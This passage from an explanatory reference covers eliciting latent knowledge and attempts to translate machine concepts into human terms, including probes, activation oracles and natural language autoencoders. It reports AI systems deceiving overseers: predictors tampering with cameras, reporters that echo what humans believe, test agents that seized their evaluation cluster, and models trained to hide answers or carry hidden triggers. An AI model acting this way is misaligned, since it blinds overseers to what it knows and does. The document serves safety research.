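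Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and their videos look just as good. More cameras would help for a while, but a more capable system might fool those too. Christiano and colleagues think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

The owner could also catch the trick by examining the predictor's computation. The predictor can't reliably predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft unless something in its computation reflects the picture in front of the lens. Information that a system uses but does not report is called latent knowledge. To extract it, the owner could add a reporter, a component that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers that the diamond is gone, the owner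 can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

For a simple test case, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. They assume that a person watching the video uses a different Bayes net. The person's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

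The desired reporter is the direct translator, which looks through the predictor's points until it finds the diamond, then converts the position into one of the person's values. The worrying alternative is the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person watching would believe, and reports that.

The owner can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure what happened. The table shows answers to the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

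| What happens | What the camera shows | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails to get in | Diamond on its stand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber carries the diamond out in full view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view, then tapes a photograph of it over the lens | The theft, then a photograph | No | No | No |
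| The robber first puts a perfect picture in front of the lens, then takes the diamond | Diamond on its stand | None, since nobody watching could tell | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer all three labelled cases correctly and differ only on the unlabelled one, so the training score gives no reason to prefer either.

Labeling mistakes would wrongly favor the human simulator over the direct translator. If the video misled the labelers in 5 of 1,000 cases, the human simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 995.

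### Attempts to train the right reporter

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for a possible world, even an unlikely one, in which that training would produce a bad reporter.

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then writes the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observer doesn't check. A reporter that imitates the observer then gets the label wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a better observer who checks all 100. That reporter matches the labels but still fails when the system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

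The builder can respond by having AI assistants run experiments and explain the results, so that operators learn enough to set up attacks based on the new knowledge. The breaker objects that this may take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the system alone, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than science does. For example, a future version of AlphaFold that predicts protein shapes might take much less computation to train than a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Later research on protein models is consistent with this, since the models predict far more than researchers have been able to explain by studying them.

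The builder can also keep the same labels and penalise a reporter for how it computes its answers. The predictor infers events roughly in order and produces the video last. A human simulator needs the video, but the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred that the robber took the diamond. A penalty for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation should therefore favour the translator.

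The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether he will steal the diamond, but it has already determined what the person watching will believe. A bad reporter can therefore answer "still there" before the translator has an answer.

### When there is no simple translation

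Each of these reporters has to connect the predictor's variables to human words, which gets harder the more the two ontologies differ. Christiano and colleagues encounter this problem in a strategy called imitative generalisation. A computer would search for the change to the human Bayes net that lets people predict videos best, and people would then use the improved net to write the labels. Ideally, the new net would add facts about transistors and keep the variable for the diamond. In the worst case, the best net discards every familiar variable, and people can predict the videos very well without knowing which part of the net represents the diamond.

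Researchers might still work out which part of a net corresponds to a given concept. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the code of a simulation in which we live, along with the program that turns the simulation into video. Finding the part of the code that corresponds to a diamond might take years, but the right answer might be obvious once somebody found it. The difficulty is describing a procedure that would recognise the right answer for any net.

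A mismatch also weakens the most natural argument for the direct translator, which is that it should be simpler. The translator is like a dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the simulator's size depends only on people, and the dictionary gets longer as the predictor moves away from human categories. Suppose that the simulator takes 1 million symbols to write down. (All the numbers are invented.)

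| What the predictor's model contains | Length of the direct translator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|
| A variable for the diamond | 1,000 | Translator |
| Atoms and their positions | 200,000 | Translator |
| Fields, several levels below atoms | 5 million | Simulator |

In the last row, a penalty on complexity would select the wrong reporter. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Implications of automated ontology identification* also worried that a strong demand for simplicity could rule out the direct translator. Penalising computation time works better, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues found a weaker counterexample to this penalty as well, and left the approach open for further research.

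Some questions may have no single right answer to translate. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether there was miasma. If the cause was flu, "yes" is the more useful answer, since something real is causing the pattern they call miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests, the answer should be "no". Christiano and colleagues think the overseers' idea of miasma is too vague for an error here to count clearly as a failure. They focus on cases like a chair that someone has secretly replaced with a copy. It may be debatable whether a chair rebuilt piece by piece is the same chair, but the claim that it looks the same because nobody touched it is plainly false.

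Mismatches with physics are easy to describe, but Christiano and colleagues do not expect them to be the most common kind. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which a system's internal variables are neither finer nor coarser than human concepts and may not resemble concepts at all. Even a small mismatch can introduce errors into a dictionary that translates a system's variables into human concepts. For example, an entry that paired KataGo's judgement of living groups with the word "alive" would be wrong for groups that form rings.

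The predictor might also lack the information people want, as some of the Othello models did when they got the board wrong. If a predictor could forecast the video without keeping track of the diamond, even a perfect reporter would have no information about the diamond to report. Christiano and colleagues exclude such cases, because they count an answer as a failure only if the system's latent knowledge includes a better one.

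### Is the worst case worth solving?

Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real network to be a tidy Bayes net, but they argue that this simple case is a fair test because a method that works on messy networks has no obvious reason to fail on a tidy one.

A more serious objection is that the worst case may never arise. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes why some researchers have become more hopeful. It was unclear how anyone would teach human values to a self-taught system like AlphaGo Zero, but language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing and seem to pick up human concepts from it. Developers also release models in small steps, so they can learn from mistakes.

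Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning. They add that looking for a method that works in every case may be easier, because researchers can reject a bad idea on paper much faster than by experiment.

Training on human text doesn't clearly favour the translator either. It teaches a model the word "diamond", but also, in detail, what people believe and how they come to be mistaken, which is the knowledge a human simulator relies on. Any benefit also wouldn't extend to self-taught systems such as AlphaZero, which don't learn from human text.

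The best recent evidence of trouble is a case of tampering. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. This resembles a system interfering with its own camera, but it doesn't show an ontology mismatch, because people could describe what the agents did in ordinary terms. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before systems are broadly superhuman.

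The report asks only for what it calls narrow elicitation, which means clear answers to questions that people already understand. It therefore already accepts the possible criticism that people don't need everything a system knows. Christiano and colleagues think narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. A person could judge how well the next 24 hours would go for her and use that to choose which future version of herself to trust. She would leave the harder questions to that future self, who would do the same in turn. They acknowledge that someone could manipulate this process gradually, without any single step looking wrong.

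Narrow elicitation would do little for anyone who wants to learn from a machine, though. It could reveal whether a vault is safe or which side is ahead in a game, but it doesn't try to explain new concepts, so anything in M−H that lacks a human name would stay there.

### The Center's work since 2021

The report's authors were optimistic about quick progress. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem is solvable, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the outlook. They could not say whether ontology mismatch accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

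By 2023 the Center was trying to avoid translation altogether. Mark Xu described its approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, in an interview (Filan, 2023). The method looks for unusual events inside a network that might warn of bad behaviour. In the vault example, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If a detector could tell that a predicted video looked good for some other reason, it could raise an alarm without translating that reason into human terms.

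*Competing with sampling* explains a more specific goal that the Alignment Research Center adopted in 2025. Researchers usually learn how a network behaves by running it on many inputs and averaging the results, and the Center wants to do better by analysing the network itself. In the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer illustrates the difference with a question about whole numbers. If a number scores +1 when it has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, what is the average score of the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion?

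As an invented example, suppose that someone checks 1,000 of the billion numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd, a difference of 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. The method Winer calls mechanistic assumes that the unchecked numbers balance out unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so it divides 40 by the full billion and gets about 0.00000004. Sampling assumes that the unseen cases resemble the seen ones, an assumption that can fail even when a reporter has answered every labelled question correctly. The mechanistic method's assumption can also be wrong, but Winer argues that there would then be a structural reason that someone could find and add to the calculation.

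The Alignment Research Center has so far worked on much simpler networks than the others in this reference. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method that estimates the average output of certain networks more accurately than sampling does, without running them. But those networks have random weights, so they contain no learned concepts. The Center has also started a public contest to improve these estimates.

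For trained networks, the Center plans to watch training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights. Winer uses AlphaZero to show what such a record might include. A short program with the rules of the games, the learning procedure and a random seed determines the whole network. That description is complete but nearly useless to a chess player, so Winer suggests adding longer, faster programs to the record.

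According to Winer, the Center has largely set aside anomaly detection, and nobody there can yet explain in detail how it would work. Christiano, who has returned to lead the Center, says its plan depends on two assumptions: that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. He thinks the first is very likely true and the second is less than 50% likely. He puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. In October 2026 he gave reporters a similar figure, closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

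### Veto or defer

Without a trustworthy reporter, an overseer who disagrees with a strong system can veto its choice or defer to it. This reference includes cases where vetoing was clearly a mistake and cases where deferring was.

| Case | Human judgement | System's judgement | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting in backgammon | Worse than slotting | Best play | System |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Probably a mistake | Best move | System, as far as anyone can tell |
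| A ring of stones about to be captured | In danger | Safe, with a 99% chance of winning | Human |
| ATP in a binding site filled with bulky amino acids | Won't fit | Stays in or near its usual place | Human, according to simulations |

The commentators in Seoul would probably have vetoed AlphaGo's move 37 if they could have. Someone who had learned from that match to trust the stronger player would have deferred to KataGo while it lost its ring of stones. Overall strength is therefore a poor guide to who is right about a particular position.

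Counting past errors isn't enough to decide whether to defer to a program either. If a person and a program disagree in 1,000 ordinary positions and the program is right in 990, always deferring to it leads to 10 errors and always overruling it leads to 990. But an opponent who knows about the 10 can steer every game towards them, as the attackers trained against KataGo did, and then a player who defers to the program will lose nearly every time.

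A reporter would help in only some of these cases. Suppose someone trained a reporter on KataGo to answer whether a group is alive. For a ring-shaped group, a direct translator would probably pass on KataGo's mistake, unless someone could find and read a part of the network that does detect rings. A human simulator would give the right answer, because ordinary players see the danger. But on move 37, a human simulator would have repeated the commentators' doubts. Which reporter is better depends on whether the network or humans have the relevant concept, and an overseer often doesn't know which of them does.

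Unlike the vault's owner, who has only the video, Go players can finish the game and count the score. That score doesn't depend on what anyone believed about a move, so it can provide labels that don't require human judgment.

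## Attempts to translate machine concepts into human terms

Games end with a score that settles disagreements. Few other subjects have an equivalent, so an overseer who wants to use what a system knows about them needs some kind of translation. Researchers have worked from different hypotheses about why translation might be possible: that people and machines arrive at the same concepts, that networks represent truth in a way people can detect, that people can coin the words they lack, or that models can describe their own activations.

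### Do people and machines arrive at the same concepts?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, hypothesises that very different learners will settle on roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, almost nothing about the gas molecules in a balloon matters to things far away from it, except a few summaries such as temperature and pressure. He expects different learners to arrive at the same summaries, and calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. If he is right, a system that guards a diamond probably has something in its model that corresponds to "diamond".

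Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. They imagine two agents that make the same predictions about the same observations but use different latents, and ask when one agent's latent must be a function of the other's.

*Natural Latents* divides the observations into two parts and sets two conditions on a latent variable. The latent must account for everything the parts have in common, so that anyone who knows it learns nothing about one part from the other. It must also be possible to work out the latent from either part alone. A plainer post, also called *Natural Latents*, illustrates this with two pictures. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones, and he adds purple lines of his own.

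| Candidate latent | Accounts for all the pictures share? | Can be worked out from either picture? |
|---|---|---|
| The green lines | Yes | Yes |
| The green lines in the left half | No | Yes |
| The green lines and Alice's purple lines | Yes | No, since Bob's picture lacks her purple lines |

The proof starts with a second agent that uses a different latent, which also accounts for everything the two pictures share. Once that latent is fixed, the pictures are independent. But the green lines read from Alice's picture always match those read from Bob's, and independent readings can always match only if neither can vary given the latent. The second agent's latent must therefore determine the green lines, so a translation exists.

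The theorem still holds when its conditions are only approximately met, but it assumes that the agents make the same predictions. This is a serious limit here, because a superhuman system is interesting where it predicts better than people. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the translation or estimate its length. KataGo gives another reason to doubt the broader hypothesis. A living group seems like a natural concept because one rule covers every shape, yet KataGo learned a substitute that fails on ring-shaped groups.

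### Measuring convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of the world, even when one model learns from images and another from text. They compared networks by checking whether each places the same items close together. If an image network puts a photograph of a dog nearest to photographs of a wolf, a fox and a cat, and a language model puts the photograph's caption nearest to captions for a wolf, a cat and a lead, the networks share two neighbours out of three. Their evidence was that better language models agreed more with image networks, although the highest agreement score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

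In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can score higher on comparisons of their internal representations simply because they are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs, so that a photograph of a dog might go with the caption of a teapot, and checking how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items. Items still had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between those neighbours no longer matched.

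In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove global convergence because it is applied to the best score over many layers. They consider the question open. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can answer it without first stating what counts as the same representation. For instance, if any linear map between networks is allowed, researchers who test 1,000 inputs on a layer of 16,384 numbers can nearly always map that layer's activations exactly onto another network's.

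*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. This matters for translation because the models compared learned mostly from photographs and text that people made, so their similarities may come from the human view of the world in that data. AlphaZero learned without such material, and even two of its training runs differed on the Ruy Lopez. Agreement about neighbours is also a weak basis for translating concepts, because it shows which items a network treats as alike but not why.

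### Can a probe find the truth?

A translator would be less necessary if a network marked the statements it treated as true in some consistent way. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) to look for such a mark. CCS doesn't need to be given correct answers and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

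The researchers wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average activations of each version, so that a probe couldn't simply detect which word was there. They then trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, minimising

$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

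The probe's loss has two terms. The first penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that assigns 50% to every answer. If the probe assigns 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the models to answer wrongly.

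Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that truth is only one of many properties that satisfy this loss. In one experiment, they added an irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", to each film review and asked whether the review was positive. The table shows the outputs that two perfect probes would give.

| Review | Added word | Truth probe: "yes", "no" | Word probe: "yes", "no" | Loss of either probe |
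|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Positive | Shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Negative | Banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Negative | Shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a language model knows without labeled data. When one of two unrelated words was added at random to each movie review, CCS often detected the word instead of the review's sentiment. When a character called Alice gave her opinion of each review, CCS could detect her opinion in the same way. A probe that detects Alice's opinion resembles a human simulator, which reports what a human observer would believe rather than what the model knows.

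Supervised probes did better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes on prompts where the models answered truthfully and tested them on prompts containing "Bob". The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in score between the two kinds of prompt, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. The models therefore still represented the correct answer when they gave the wrong one. However, the researchers had the correct answers, and the models could already give them before being trained to make errors.

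By 2026 this modest form of the idea had held up better than the hope of finding truth without labels. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which a linear probe predicted whether a model's answer was correct, while the model's stated confidence was almost useless. Neither result helps with questions whose answers people cannot label as correct or incorrect.

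### Strong students and weak teachers

OpenAI studied a related hope in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), with a weak model standing in for human overseers. The weak model labelled examples, with mistakes, and a stronger model trained on those labels. The researchers measured how much of the gap the stronger model closed. If the weak model scores 40%, the strong one scores 80% when it trains on correct labels, and it scores 60% when it trains on the weak labels, it has recovered half the gap. (The numbers are invented.)

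On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 recovered close to 80% of the gap between the supervisor's performance and what the student could achieve when trained on correct answers. This required training that encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers. On chess puzzles, where students had to name the best move, they recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. They could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was close to them in ability, but for any given supervisor, a stronger student recovered less. Training a chain of models, each supervised by a slightly weaker one, improved the results.

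A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 already had a good idea of what a positive review is, so the weak labels only had to indicate which concept to use. The OpenAI researchers raise the same worry, because the models' training text included human writing about these tasks. Knowledge that a future system discovered itself might be harder to bring out. The researchers also warn that a superhuman student might be very good at imitating its teacher's errors.

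OpenAI dissolved the team behind the study in May 2024. The study's chess results come closest to addressing the problem of superhuman concepts, and they are its least encouraging.

### Coining new words

All of this assumes that the question is already in human language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines each have concepts the other lacks, and that both need new words for them. Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study, which tried to teach new concepts through puzzles, without words.

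A language model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word it reads. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a new word for a concept to the model's vocabulary and use it in ordinary sentences. They train only the new word's embedding, on examples of responses that do or don't show the concept. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves as before when the word is absent.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, used new words to control flattery, incorrect answers and the length of a model's responses. They also asked the model what each word meant. It described a word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model still showed the behaviour.

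Some of the descriptions worked although they made little sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a word that researchers trained to produce single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking it for "a lack answer" did make its responses much shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, which translate one machine term into another.

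The main weakness of training a new word for a concept is that someone must first collect responses that show the concept. If the concept is flattery or length, that person already understands it. For a concept in M−H, which the machine has and humans lack, the examples would have to come from the machine, as AlphaZero's prototypes did. The new word would then be a reliable label for whatever those examples have in common. A person who learned to use the word might come to understand the concept, as children learn many words from examples, but a test on the model can't show that.

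### Asking another model to read the activations

Hewitt and colleagues asked a model about a word, but more recent tools let researchers ask about the activations themselves. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A researcher records the activations while the target model reads some text, inserts them at marked places in the oracle's input, and adds a question, such as whether the text is positive. The training set had about a million examples, including questions about the target model's instructions and exercises in predicting the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded.

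The hardest tests used models trained to conceal information. In one, 20 models gave hints about a word without stating it, and the oracle had to name the word. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a network's internals. The oracle had never trained on the activations of a model altered in this way, so it was generalizing beyond its training data.

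An activation oracle's wrong answers look just like its right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* notes that an oracle answers in plain sentences without indicating how certain it is, and cites a safety test in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for a wrong answer. Either the concept is missing from the activations, or it is there but the oracle fails to put it into words. The question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian could say yes because that is a plausible reply.

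Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to avoid leading questions. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for a small error between the original activation $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$. The researchers report the share of variation explained:

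$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the text is no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions sometimes led to a discovery. Early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data, in which someone had translated a prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

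Many of the individual claims are false. For text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentions. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved.

### Representations without words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigates which activations a model can put into words. Its Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the model's tendency to produce each word, now or later in the text. The measurement is averaged over 1,000 prompts to capture the words the model is generally disposed to produce, whether or not it is currently producing them. For any activation, the lens gives a ranked list of words.

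The lists can reveal steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps like this changed the answer as intended 70% of the time. Interventions of this kind are missing for AlphaZero's new concepts.

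The directions that match words account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, with about 25 of them active at once. The remaining variation includes information the model uses. When asked to continue a passage with lines of about 46 characters, the model broke its lines in the right place, but no number appeared in the word lists. When the researchers swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the line breaks stayed where they were. When asked directly for the length of a line, the model answered 46, numbers appeared in the lists, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

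The model could therefore put the count into words when a question required it, but it did the routine task without doing so. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful habit might also operate without being put into words, and they don't claim that monitoring these words is enough to keep a model safe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be unverbalizable, meaning that no question would get the model to state it. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to say what the trigger is.

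A concept that people lack is even harder to translate. The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, which is mostly words and pieces of words that people wrote. An idea without a name could appear as several loosely related words or as a list that makes no sense. Gurnee and colleagues find lists they can't interpret and don't know whether these are noise, unnamed concepts or something they have failed to recognise.

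### How to catch a fluent mistake

A translation that reads well but is wrong is more dangerous than one that reads badly, because it invites less suspicion. Reconstruction turns out to be a poor guard against such errors. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The verbaliser normally starts by learning from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a text. In the experiment, one copy learned from those guesses and another from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false.

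| Starting material | Variation explained | Plausible claims before reconstruction training | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two reconstruct almost equally well. One explanation is that both describe the last word of the text correctly, and an earlier experiment found that this part of the description contributes most to reconstruction. Another is that false statements can act as a code. For example, Claude falsely guessed that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. If a verbaliser always made that claim about such textiles, the reconstructor could learn to turn "Portuguese fishing villages" into the right activation.

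Large models do better. According to the same post, 64% of the claims about themes from the tool for Claude Opus 4.6 were plausible, though only 24% of its claims about details were. Its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than the small model's, which is more evidence that the score doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructions hardly got worse, so the wording doesn't seem to contain a hidden code. But translation would preserve false claims too, such as the one about Portuguese villages. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though only on average. True claims also tended to recur at neighbouring words, but a consistent mistake would recur too.

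Editing a description gives stronger evidence. After seeing a rule that rewarded even numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the same way worked only about half the time, and the new verses were sometimes garbled.

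This check works because anyone can predict what a model should do if it believes that even numbers are penalised. If nobody has the concept, an overseer wouldn't know how an edit should change the model's behaviour. The verbaliser also starts from guesses that Claude writes in existing words about text it can read. A verbaliser for AlphaZero would have to start from descriptions of positions by someone who lacks the concept, and it could get a good reconstruction score by describing everything except the concept.

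People could test a description of a machine concept even if they cannot judge whether it sounds right. One group of strong players could study the description before solving new puzzles, while a comparison group reads an equally fluent description of a different concept. The grandmaster study had no comparison group. If both groups improve equally, the description has added nothing beyond practice.
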